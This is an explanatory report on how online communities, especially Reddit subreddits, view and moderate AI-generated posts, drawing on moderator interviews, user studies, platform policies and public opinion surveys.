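# Community attitudes toward AI-generated content and how they shape moderation

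## What AI-generated content is and who moderates it

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video produced wholly or largely by a generative AI model. A generative model is software, such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, that makes new material in response to an instruction. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of people, circulated online before 2020, but the volume of AI material grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since then, the people who run and use online forums, encyclopedias and social networks have had to decide whether they want it there. These decisions are part of moderation, which means deciding which posts to keep, label, show to fewer readers or remove, and which accounts to bar from posting.

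The share of AI-generated content varies widely by site. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites an estimate of about 16% across the internet. She puts the professional network LinkedIn at up to 40%, and Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit at only around 5%. Gilbert, who studies online communities and helps moderate one, credits part of the gap to the volunteers who look after Reddit and Wikipedia. That is plausible, but the gap may also reflect people's different reasons for using LinkedIn and an encyclopedia. The LinkedIn figure may be too broad, because *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports an estimate above 40% for long-form posts only.

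### Generated posts, assisted writing and bots

People arguing about "AI content" tend to conflate fully generated posts, AI-assisted writing and automated accounts. A fully generated post has words or a picture made by a model, with little more than an instruction from a person. AI-assisted writing is a person's own text that AI has corrected, translated or reworded. An automated account, or bot, is one run by software, whatever it posts.

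*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) includes an example of each, drawn from interviews with fifteen Reddit moderators. Reddit is made up of topic communities called subreddits, each with its own moderators and rules. On r/WritingPrompts, where members write stories to practise their craft, a moderator objected to people who feed the prompt to ChatGPT and post the result. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, described an expert who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. The moderator considered this a perfectly good use of the tool. Bots using ChatGPT also attacked r/AskHistorians, and its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to stop them.

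No single rule handles all of these well. A ban on everything AI touches blocks both the pasted story and the German historian. If a subreddit instead asks posters to declare their use of AI, the historian can easily comply, but the pasted story, even when honestly labeled, still gives nobody any practice. Bots keep posting under either rule, since "Bots obviously don't read rules", as a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive put it. A test of whether a human controls the account would catch the bots but let the pasted story through.

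Reddit's management has chosen that last approach for the whole site. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "App" label for permitted bots and a check that a human runs any account that behaves suspiciously. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), he set no site-wide rule on AI text that people post and left that question to each community. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman expects the checks to be rare and that Reddit may restrict an account that fails one.

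AI-assisted writing causes moderators the most trouble because the amount of AI help varies. One r/changemyview moderator would accept a post if the words were sufficiently the poster's own, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT". Members of r/WritingPrompts have argued that a chatbot is another writing tool, like a spellchecker, but the moderators have rejected the comparison and ban AI content without exception.

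Companies also define AI-generated content differently. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the policies of 40 large social media platforms and found that only nine define the term or a related one. TikTok counts anything that machine learning has "generated or modified". Pixiv, an art-sharing site, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A drawing that its maker retouched with AI is therefore AI-generated content under TikTok's definition but not under Pixiv's. Gao and colleagues include AI-assisted work, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of researchers who use the term more narrowly. European officials have struggled with the same boundary. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes and on some AI text about matters of public interest, and a voluntary code explains how to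 comply. An early draft of the code separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the second draft dropped the distinction (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

Researchers can still measure the difference between AI-generated and AI-edited text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with some 273,000 that AI had edited. Fully generated text had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy (roughly, less predictable wording) than human text. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the human original, and its entropy was lower. An AI detector, software that estimates whether AI made a text or image, may therefore learn to spot generated text and still misjudge edited text. People who try to spot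 AI by eye make similar distinctions. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) catalogued reasons for suspicion, many of them in Wikipedia's in-house abbreviations, including separate labels for text that looks AI-edited, suspected AI translation and pages that an AI agent created.

Users also call low-effort, mass-produced AI content "AI slop", a pejorative term. It is a judgement about effort and quantity, so it would not apply to the historian's translation, even though ChatGPT chose every English word in it. Huffman said that "before there was AI slop, there was slop" to defend Reddit's hands-off approach to AI text.

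### The company, the volunteers and the users

Moderation happens at three levels. The company that owns a platform writes the terms that bind everyone on it, runs detection software across the whole site and can delete any account. On sites like Reddit, Discord and Facebook Groups, volunteer moderators from each community write and enforce its own rules. Users vote, report and block, and they accuse others of posting AI-generated content.

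Volunteers have a good deal of freedom within limits that the company sets. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) gives the example of Reddit's Moderator Code of Conduct, which applies to every subreddit's team. Volunteers also depend on the company for their tools. An r/news moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that moderators have more tools than ordinary users, and that Reddit's staff have something "much more sophisticated". For years, the main tool Reddit has given moderators has been Automoderator, a bot that scans new posts for words and patterns they specify. Horne's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (August 2026) describes an optional successor, the Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Reddit had tried it in more than 700 communities by then.

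Users help moderate AI-generated content, and the r/news moderator called them "the first line of defense." Their votes decide what others see, although Gilbert points out that Reddit's voting rewards early answers over good ones, which is a problem when a chatbot can answer in seconds. Users' accusations can also affect moderation. Under Huffman's plan, comments that call an account a bot become a signal for Reddit's detection systems, and some users worried that hostile groups would exploit this against people they disagree with. The r/AskHistorians team, by contrast, removes all public accusations of AI use.

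Not every site has all three levels. The main feeds of TikTok, YouTube and X have no volunteers who own a space, so users complain directly to the company. Wikipedia has volunteers with special powers, but any reader can correct an article, so *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) classes it as crowdsourced moderation, along with the Community Notes that users attach to posts on X. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, has no single owner. *Federating Governance* (2026) places shared technical protocols at its top level, with each server's rules and the conduct of individuals below them.

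### The choices open to a moderator

A moderator, paid or unpaid, who meets a post that AI made or may have made has six basic options.

| Choice | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The post stays, under the ordinary rules | Flickr recommends that users disclose AI but does not insist (Gao and colleagues) |
| Require disclosure | The poster must declare the use of AI | YouTube, for realistic altered or synthetic media (Gao and colleagues) |
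| Label | The platform attaches the notice itself | TikTok, whose users cannot take an automatic label off (Gao and colleagues) |
| Show less | The post stays but reaches fewer people | Medium, for fully AI-generated articles (Gao and colleagues) |
| Remove | The post comes down | Yelp, for reviews that a chatbot drafted or revised (Gao and colleagues) |
| Ban the account | The poster can no longer post | r/WritingPrompts, for any use of AI (Lloyd and colleagues) |

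Gao and colleagues gathered the platform policies between April and June 2025, and some may have changed since. A disclosure label is a notice, added by the poster or the platform, that AI made or helped make a post. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) also defines moderation broadly, including demotion, removal, account suspension and demonetisation, which means cutting off the money a post earns.

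The options differ in how much a moderator has to know about where a post came from. A moderator can allow a post without knowing this. A disclosure rule relies on the poster, who does know, so it works only as far as posters are honest. Every other option requires a person or software to identify AI content, and they are often wrong. The harm from a mistake increases down the table. Someone whose own work is wrongly judged to be AI-generated (a false positive) might get an irritating label or be removed from the community. Gao and colleagues think this is why Medium and Yelp rely more on showing AI content to fewer people than on finding and deleting all of it.

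Moderators also choose how much to automate. Those who use the Rules Hub can have it flag a suspect post for a person to read, or let it remove the post. An r/changemyview moderator distrusted AI detectors, so the team always tries to talk to the user as well.

### Two senses of legitimacy

People call a moderation decision legitimate in two senses. In the descriptive sense, the people subject to it accept it as rightly made. In the normative sense, they have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Surveys and observation can show whether people accept a decision, but not whether they have good reason to.

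Support for a rule and acceptance of a decision made under it can each exist without the other. The subreddit r/CryptoCurrency banned AI content through its regular process, in which members discuss an issue, make proposals and vote on them. That is about as good as evidence of acceptance gets on Reddit. But a moderator there could still ban a member who wrote every word of a post because the phrasing sounded like a chatbot. The vote would give that member no reason to accept the ban, because the community voted for a rule against AI content, not human writing. Such errors do happen, and Gilbert writes that her own team has banned real people it took for bots.

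An r/AskHistorians moderator complained that AI answers look thoroughly researched because they include citations, some of them fake. Moderators would be right to remove such an answer even if it had hundreds of upvotes, though many readers would be annoyed.

Acceptance of AI-generated content also changes over time. Members of r/museum, an art subreddit, objected politely to AI images, so the moderators banned them. When the moderators gradually allowed some back, a counter-protest followed. People who dislike a subreddit's rule can also leave for another one, so agreement among those who remain may not reflect the views of those who left.

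### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews are the best source for the reasons behind moderators' views. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed each moderator for 71 minutes on average, long enough for someone to explain why an AI translation is fine but a pasted AI story is not. But they interviewed only moderators of subreddits that restrict AI, so their work cannot show how common those views are. The interviews also took place in the summer of 2023, and some of the complaints are about the weaknesses of that year's models.

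Surveys measure how widely people hold an opinion, or at least state it. A Pew survey that Gilbert cites found that nearly three quarters of Americans think it important to be able to tell AI content from human content, while more than half are not confident that they can. Answering a survey takes little effort, and the answers do not show what the same people do when they read a feed.

Studying behaviour requires data from the platforms. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* found an association between AI assistance and greater response to an author's LinkedIn posts. AI may not be the cause, because an author who takes it up may change topics or start posting more often at the same time. Research of this kind also depends on software to estimate which posts AI helped to write.

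Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers control which version of a post each person sees. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports a null result in its pre-registered analysis, which researchers commit to before they see the data. This does not contradict the engagement finding, because clicking "like" is different from trusting the author, and people in a study may read more carefully than people scrolling at work.

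Gao and colleagues scraped 2,518 web pages and found explicit rules on AI-generated content at 27 of the 40 platforms they studied, but they warn that platforms may not follow their written rules. The absence of a rule is also hard to interpret. In an earlier count, Lloyd and colleagues found that subreddits for social support were less likely than others to have an AI rule, but after their interviews they doubted that this meant a lack of concern.

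Case histories show how a community reached its decision, which a count of rules does not. In late 2022 and early 2023, r/CryptoCurrency let people use AI for part of a post if they mentioned it. Many did not, the quality of posts fell, and only then did members vote for a ban. This is one moderator's account of one community, but it gives a reason for the ban that the text of the rule would not.

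## What moderators and users say they object to

Two of the main studies of objections to AI content drew on people who were likely to object. Lloyd and colleagues chose such people deliberately, to learn the reasons for rules against AI. In the summer of 2023 they downloaded the rules of Reddit's public communities and, starting with the largest, wrote to the moderators of 60 subreddits whose rules restricted AI or seemed to cover it. They also asked moderators to pass the invitation on, and advertised on social media. The fifteen participants moderated more than 100 subreddits between them, ranging from fewer than ten members to over 32 million. Lloyd interviewed each participant around six questions, by video, audio, email or Reddit message, and two of the researchers sorted about 400 passages from the transcripts into themes.

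The study therefore cannot show how common opposition is, and it left out communities that have embraced AI. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), the rules of r/aiArt forbid members from questioning whether an image came from an AI tool, and r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work. The moderator counts below include only those who raised a subject in a fairly open conversation. Nine complained about quality, for example, but the other six may have agreed and spent the time on something else.

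Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, studied ordinary users through 516 posts and comments written between January 2023 and October 2025 in six subreddits. Two of these, r/AIfreakout and r/aifails, discuss AI oddities in general, and the other four deal with TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. Every item had to contain the phrase "AI slop", so this sample also leans towards complaint. One researcher coded the material and the other reviewed the result. They altered the quotations slightly so that nobody could trace the posters, so the wording below is close to the original but not exact.

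| Theme, as Li and Banks name it | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional defects | 305 | Faults in the content, including the fact that no human made it |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Platforms pushing the content at people who do not want it |
| User resistance | 103 | Blaming those responsible, warning others, blocking, leaving |
| Entertainment outcomes | 80 | Enjoyment, and nostalgia for an older internet |

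The counts add up to more than 516 because a single post could fall under several themes.

### Poor answers and malformed videos

The nine moderators who complained about quality objected to different faults, depending on what their members come for. One said that AI answers on r/AskHistorians imitate the depth of a normal reply but contain "frequent glaring errors in both style and content". Four moderators, all from subreddits that prize accuracy, objected specifically to invented facts. One of them, from r/explainlikeimfive, where members explain difficult things in simple words, called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator". The r/AskHistorians team also worried that readers would believe the false answers and later stop trusting the whole subreddit.

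Others found AI-generated content dull. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said it was "not enjoyable to read", and another complained of general, hedged answers that never address the question. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a forum for players of the video game, thought low-effort posts also discouraged members from writing their own.

These remarks concern the chatbots of 2023 or earlier. Gilbert, an r/AskHistorians moderator, said the first ChatGPT posts there, in December 2022, were "pretty easy to spot" because they were shallow and often false (VICE's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*). One moderator whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed expected AI to remain incapable of historical work for the foreseeable future, until it gained "a sense of truth, or at least coherence". Models have become far more accurate and coherent since then, and those moderators might put things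 differently today. Boran (2026), in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, still cites Lloyd and colleagues' interviews with fifteen moderators as research on what is happening to Reddit now.

Several moderators said that AI content was off-topic, a complaint in the quality group that does not depend on quality. On r/itookapicture, where people share photographs and photographic technique, moderators try to keep out both AI images and compositions that people made by other means. A better image generator would not resolve this objection, since its output still would not be a photograph.

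Users in the slop study mostly complained about pictures and video. Li and Banks counted 108 mentions of visual defects, such as cats with human bodies, faces that blend into one another, and a sign reading "expror" instead of "exit". Another 63 were about plots that make no sense, in which characters get money from nowhere or change location without explanation. A further 39 were about falsehoods. Some were trivial, but one poster described parents who gave up prescribed medical treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements.

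The second largest group of defects, with 92 mentions, was moral. People objected to videos of puppies left on railway tracks, kittens in blenders, abducted children and sexual violence, often with cute animals as the main characters. "Why are so many AI slop videos about animal abuse?" one asked. Black cats always seemed to be the villains. The moderators interviewed said little about such content. The closest remark came from a moderator of r/Zelda, another gaming forum, who had seen people use AI to make commercial and adult material faster than before, all of kinds the subreddit already banned. Moderators may have said less because a subreddit with working rules against cruelty or pornography can apply them to a video regardless of whether AI made it, while someone scrolling through TikTok has no such rules to apply.

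### Wanting a person on the other end

Ten of the fifteen moderators worried about how AI affects relations between members, and all ten gave the same basic reason, that their communities exist for people to share what people have made. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator said that even when the AI's answer is right, "the purpose of this site is for people to write in their own words". Anyone who wants an answer from a machine can already use Google. At r/changemyview, where members post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it, a moderator pointed out that nobody can change a poster's view if the poster has not stated one. "This is ChatGPT's view", the moderator said, and anyone who wanted to argue with ChatGPT could do so.

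Six moderators came from communities of practice, groups whose members improve a skill by practicing it and commenting on one another's work. They were also concerned about learning, since a critique of a chatbot's story helps neither the critic nor the person who posted it. One r/WritingPrompts moderator called AI content "antithetical to everything" the subreddit is about.

Four of the communities show how much a subreddit's purpose shapes the objection. Lloyd and colleagues recorded the threat and level of concern listed below for each.

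| Subreddit | What members do | Main threat from AI | AI use that a moderator would accept | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Experts answer questions about history | Less accurate information | Translating an expert's own answer | Medium |
| r/WritingPrompts | Write stories for practice | Less skill development | None | High |
| r/changemyview | Argue over a stated opinion | Less human connection | Polishing, if the words are still largely the poster's | Low |
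| r/itookapicture | Share photographs and technique | Less skill development | Help with wording, or art, if nobody is deceived | Medium |

Moderators who strongly object to AI-generated content in principle are not always very worried about it. In 2023, moderators of r/changemyview thought AI posts defeated the whole point of their forum, but the issue did not concern them much. One expected AI to make trolling easier but thought the team would still recognise trolls. Two years later, as Lloyd and colleagues mention, the subreddit's members were outraged to learn that researchers had been posting undisclosed AI comments there.

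Some moderators objected to AI content on ideological grounds unrelated to conversations in their own subreddits. The moderators of one creative community, unnamed in the study, refused it out of solidarity with artists and authors whose work AI companies had used for training without consent or payment. In this sample, these objections came mainly from fan communities, such as those for video games.

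Users of slop-related subreddits also objected to where content came from, but less often. Li and Banks found 35 mentions of "provenance deficiencies", where people rejected something because no human had created it. The clearest case is an AI-generated image with a message of acceptance for trans children. Commenters liked the message, but one wrote "Good message bad execution" and another wanted a human artist to redraw it. In a different thread, a poster compared AI videos with Elsagate, a scandal over disturbing YouTube videos aimed at children, and conceded that even those had involved more artistry and effort.

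Many of these remarks mix two objections, one to being deceived and one to the content being artificial. Collins (2026) separates them in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*. An anthropologist, he collected posts and comments about AI from r/antiwork (8,263), r/professors (4,426) and r/dating (2,716), and used software to group the most frequent word pairs into topics. He then placed the topics on a grid of deception and authenticity. He classes men having a chatbot write their messages to women as both deceptive and inauthentic, and people rehearsing a conversation with a chatbot as inauthentic but not deceptive.

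The essay is weak evidence about AI content in online communities because its posts are about AI at work, in the classroom and in courtship, not AI posts on a forum. Collins also assigned the places on the grid himself and admits that others could dispute them. One of the ten r/antiwork topics was about Boeing whistleblowers. The essay's distinction between kinds of objection is still useful. The r/itookapicture moderator did not mind AI art "as long as it is not being used deceptively", so an honest label should answer most of that objection. A label would not satisfy the r/explainlikeimfive moderator, who would not want the post even if it was labeled as AI-generated.

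People go to emotional support communities to hear from others who have been through the same thing, so these communities may feel this most strongly. Lloyd and colleagues suspect so, but they have little direct evidence. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of subreddits for people recovering from opioid misuse, reports that an AI reply can appear to fit a group's norms, and so pass a quality check, yet still be inappropriate and possibly risky for the person who asked for help. The study suggests a tag that discourages AI replies to posts asking about lived experience or medical matters, or where someone is at high risk. However, the researchers judged the replies themselves, and members of such groups may see them differently.

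### The work of keeping it out

Eight moderators described malicious uses of AI and doubted that their existing methods could handle them. Spam, harassment and covert advertising were on Reddit long before generative AI, but AI makes them easier to carry out and harder to recognise. On r/CryptoCurrency, companies or their supporters posted promotion disguised as a user's own research into a coin. A moderator of r/politics associated AI mostly with trolling, or with people who could not be bothered to write their own comments.

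Five of the moderators, from the largest subreddits, had seen attacks on the community as a whole. The most elaborate was on r/news, where somebody used automated comments to build up karma on a set of accounts and then used those accounts to push a particular story. Karma is the points Reddit users earn when others vote for their posts, and many subreddits let only accounts with enough of it take part. The r/news moderator wasn't very concerned about an occasional AI post staying up for a few hours, but worried about AI "creating a veneer of legitimacy for bad actors".

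The workload also bothered moderators. Three said AI had added to it, because a chatbot can write a long answer in seconds, while a volunteer has to read all of it and has only unreliable signs of AI use to go on. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator said AI posts were far from the most common reason for removals but called them "the most threatening concern". The r/CryptoCurrency moderator was less concerned, saying that AI would have been among the top worries in early 2023 but that things had calmed down quite a bit by the summer.

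Ordinary users in the slop study were angry that telling the platform what they did not want had made no difference. Some had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, and others had erased a decade of viewing history to reset their recommendations, only for the same cat videos to come back. Li and Banks counted 43 complaints about repetitive feeds and 41 about platforms getting worse in general. Nineteen posters suspected that bots were inflating likes. In 60 cases, posters blamed the people who make the videos, advertisers, or technology executives. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's owner Meta, was called "Patient 0" for liking an AI image.

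Another complaint concerns chatbots more than the posts they write. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 users of question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and interviewed eleven in more depth in August and November 2025. Respondents rated how often they commented, answered and asked questions before and after AI tools arrived. All three scores fell, and commenting fell most, from an average of 3.37 to 2.48. Respondents gave both ratings from memory in a single questionnaire, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The only moderator interviewed said that AI "makes communities quieter". Another interviewee, who had written for such sites for eleven years, resented the platforms for licensing users' work to AI companies: "I create content, and they sold mine."

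### What they accept and what they enjoy

All fifteen moderators thought the harm from AI outweighed the good, but several saw some good in it. Three said it could help people with weak English write better posts. An r/AskHistorians moderator had some sympathy for people who paste in a chatbot's answer, because they may want to be part of such a well-regarded subreddit but lack the knowledge to contribute properly. Another moderator suggested that Reddit might benefit from using AI posts to liven up a quiet subreddit, where people would comment and see advertisements, but had no plan to try this.

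Many of the people in the slop study enjoyed what they called slop. Li and Banks coded 68 expressions of enjoyment, from "This is the AI slop that I want", about a cute cat, to fondness for a video of people falling off a cliffside ride. The enjoyment was often partly ironic. The share of people who enjoy AI videos is probably higher than the study suggests, because it leaves out people who enjoy them without using the word "slop".

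Others defended AI content by arguing that slop is bad by definition, so good AI content isn't slop. Some creators who combine AI material with a lot of their own work made a more serious argument, that the label erases their effort. "Why is this one disqualifying by default?" one asked, referring to AI as one of many tools an artist may use. Moderators of r/WritingPrompts heard a similar argument comparing AI to spellcheckers and were not persuaded.

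These disagreements led Li and Banks to include the audience's reaction in their definition. They define slop as "audience-contested" AI-generated content that has "constitutional defects" and that "platform logics" enable. In other words, slop is faulty AI content that viewers argue about and that platforms help spread through recommendations and payments to creators. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition requires only very low quality, whether or not AI is involved. Li and Banks's definition accounts for one person laughing at a video that disgusts another. But it would be hard to use as a rule, because moderators would have to know how viewers will react to a post before deciding whether it qualifies. The definition also counts the lack of a human maker as a defect, so an otherwise flawless AI picture could be slop if enough people objected to it on principle.

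### Where moderators and users part

Moderators and users agree more on the value of human work than on who should protect it. Pang and colleagues found that more than half of their respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts, and nearly half rated its quality below that of human work. Interviewees said they go to a chatbot for speed and to other people when they need experience or judgement. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through Reddit, Zhihu, a survey-exchange site and their own university, and 123 of the 217 respondents lived in Asia, so the proportions may not hold for other users.

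Moderators and users also dislike the arguments over AI use. A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that the possibility of AI use leads members to accuse one another, which the moderator considered uncivil. One of Pang's interviewees said, "When fights break out over who used AI, I just click away."

Moderators and users differ over who should act. In open-ended answers, 38 of the survey's respondents asked for stricter controls, and readers who mostly browse expected moderators or the platform to ensure that content was reliable. But the moderator in Pang's study admitted that he and his friends could not promise that the posts they approve come from humans. He was also less hostile to AI than many users. He had seen AI-generated diagrams and comics that explained scientific ideas well, and he struggled to decide what to do with them because his subreddit bans AI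 content. Not all moderators shared his view. Another, who answered the survey but withdrew from the interview, wrote that "Reddit is my pure and unpolluted land and AI is contaminating it."

How much people contribute may affect their views on AI content more than whether they moderate. Among the people Pang and colleagues interviewed, the four who regularly post or comment were the most guarded. They worried that AI answers would flatten expertise and that good human answers would earn less recognition. The six who mainly read were more favourable and valued speed over authorship, although one of them said they would never use AI. These groups are small, and Pang and colleagues only speculate that participation and strictness are linked. The link is plausible, because someone who has spent years building a reputation on a site has more to lose from an AI rival than someone who wants a quick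 answer and leaves.

Users can be more lenient than moderators. On 24 October 2026, r/opensource, a forum for software whose code anyone may read and reuse, barred AI projects and added other requirements. According to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026), these requirements shut out people who maintain a project alone and people who do not speak English. The ban covers posts translated by AI, the use that moderators in the 2023 interviews were most willing to allow. A backlash followed within days, and the moderators promised to review the rules (*Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, Popular AI, 2026).

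Users can also be stricter than moderators. When the moderators of r/twinpeaks, a subreddit for fans of the television series, decided to allow AI art, members protested by flooding it with AI pictures of the show's FBI agent and ChatGPT-written scripts. According to 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*, the moderators reversed the decision after about two days and deleted the pictures. The protesters were the members who cared enough to make and post this material. Fans who were content with AI art, or who had no opinion, had no comparable way to be heard.

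## What people say in surveys and how they behave on platforms

Polls reach people whom interviews and protests miss, including those who scroll past AI content and never mention it. But few pollsters ask about posts in online communities. Most ask about AI in general, news, brands, or "content" without saying where it appears, so researchers have to infer how the public feels about AI posts from those answers.

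### Worry about AI and opinions of AI content

Americans are wary of AI in general. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, so the results should be close to those for the whole adult population. Half of the respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In February 2026, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

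Neither figure is good evidence about posts. In the February survey, respondents also wrote down the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first at 29%, while 7% named images and videos and 2% named social media, so most people who think AI is moving too fast are probably not thinking of their feeds. Some people who worry about AI still use it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, at least 12% must both use them and think AI is advancing too quickly. Twenty-four percent use chatbots to create or edit images or videos.

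Two more relevant questions from 2025 asked how important it was to respondents to be able to tell whether AI or people had made the pictures, videos and text they see, and how confident they were that they could. Being able to tell was extremely or very important to 76%, and not too important or not at all important to 6%. But only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, while 35% were somewhat confident and 53% had little or no confidence. Gilbert's Pew figures probably come from this survey. The answers show that many people want to know whether content is AI-made, which is different from objecting to it, since someone can enjoy an AI picture and still want to know that it is one.

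People's confidence that they can spot AI content depends a good deal on how pollsters word the question. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a survey by the technology site CNET in which 44% of US adults who use social media were confident that they could tell real content from content that AI had created or altered. That is close to Pew's total of 47% who were at least somewhat confident. In a YouGov poll for Meltwater's *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), 62% of Americans agreed with the statement "I think I can spot AI-generated content". That wording is easy to agree with, and respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Meltwater sells media-monitoring software and writes for companies that worry about their brands, but its survey is still useful because it covers several countries. YouGov polled 9,869 adults in Australia, Canada,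 France, Germany, Singapore, the UK and the US between 26 February and 5 March 2026, according to Angelo's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*.

Confidence in spotting AI content was highest in Canada, at 66%, and lowest in France (48%) and Germany (47%). It varied more by age. 80% of 18- to 24-year-olds thought they could spot AI content, compared with 40% of people aged 55 and over. These are self-assessments, so the younger group may be no better at it. Across the seven countries, 87% worried that they or others would be unable to tell real content from AI fabrications.

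### Labels, bans and where people accept AI

Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025) reports that 71% of 1,509 US adults polled between 30 July and 4 August 2025 favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had "generated or heavily modified". Another 6% were opposed, and 23% were neutral or unsure. Respondents did not have to weigh drawbacks, such as a label on a photograph that its owner had only retouched. The wording also did not specify who should attach the label, which matters to a volunteer moderator with no reliable way of knowing what AI made.

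People may want AI labels without trusting them. YouGov (2024) found that 48% of Britons would distrust the accuracy of AI labels on social media, while 19% would trust it. Among those aged 16 to 34, 31% would trust the labels, compared with 12% of those aged 55 and over. The poll is two years old, and people have seen many more labels since.

Removal has much less support than labelling. EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes* reports that in the CNET survey, 51% thought the internet needed better AI labels and 21% supported a total ban on AI-generated content on social media. People who oppose a ban covering every site may still approve of one on r/WritingPrompts, since it leaves AI stories available on the rest of the internet. People agree most about impersonation. In an Ipsos poll, 84% wanted protection for individuals against unauthorised AI copies of their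 voice or likeness (Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds*).

Whether people accept AI content depends on its purpose. Meltwater's respondents said whether they found generative AI acceptable in seven contexts:

| Context | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | 53% |
| Product advertising | 47% |
| Education | 44% |
| Customer service | 39% |
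| Influencer marketing | 28% |
| News reporting | 21% |
| Political advertising | 18% |

British and American respondents were the most opposed to AI in news, with 82% and 78% calling it unacceptable. In Singapore, 35% found it acceptable, the highest share of the seven countries. AI use in influencer marketing, the context closest to a post in a feed, was also unpopular. That may be because influencers ask followers to trust them personally, or because people dislike influencer marketing whoever writes it.

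The public's concerns also differ in emphasis from those of moderators. Ten of the fifteen moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would spoil relations between members. In the seven-country poll, 73% worried about fake news and scams and 69% about incorrect or misleading information, but only 43% worried that AI content might lack creativity or a human perspective. The question was about making videos, images and sounds, though, so respondents were probably not thinking of forum conversations.

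People also care about how much of the work AI did. In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,014 British adults when a news outlet should disclose its use of AI. Disclosure was supported by 71% for article summaries, 60% for story ideas and 49% for proofreading. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, found the same pattern. According to MediaPost's *Leaning Into AI*, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 21% with AI news that had a human in the loop. News outlets promise accuracy in a way that strangers on Reddit do not, so these percentages may not apply to posts. Attitudes toward posts probably still change gradually as AI does more of the work, since moderators also distinguished polishing from writing.

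Much of the public is indifferent. In the same 2025 study, Pew Research Center asked people to imagine seven situations, such as finding out that AI had made a painting they really liked. Reactions to all seven were more negative than positive, but in each, many people said the news would not change their view.

### How much AI content people see

People can't avoid AI content they dislike if it is everywhere, and most Americans think they see a lot of it. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 20% said they always saw AI on social media and 36% said they often did. These are impressions, and people who are bad at recognizing AI content may greatly overestimate or underestimate how much they see.

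The best-known measurements come from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. On 24 April 2026 it released a Chrome extension that checks posts as a user scrolls past them. From results that users chose to share, Pangram collected 1,002,627 unique posts of at least 50 words from five sites. The Decoder reproduces Pangram's table of posts that its software judged fully AI-generated between April and June.

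| Site | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Quora was not among the five sites.

Reddit's overall share was 4.4%, close to the 5% that Gilbert cites and credits partly to volunteer moderators. PPC Land adds that replies made up 72% of what the extension scanned on Reddit, and 98.1% of them were human-written. AI had written 11.6% of top-level posts, the ones that start a thread. Much of Reddit's low share is therefore due to people mostly going there to reply to one another. That doesn't explain everything, because long posts on Reddit were still about a third as likely to be AI-generated as long posts on LinkedIn. Moderators probably deserve some of the credit for that, since the extension didn't count posts they had already removed.

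404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* quotes Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, calling the figures a "lower bound". He argues that people who install a detector care more than most about AI content and are more likely to block those who post it. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI writing, in which case the figures would be too high for everyone else. Nobody can tell from the extension data which effect is larger.

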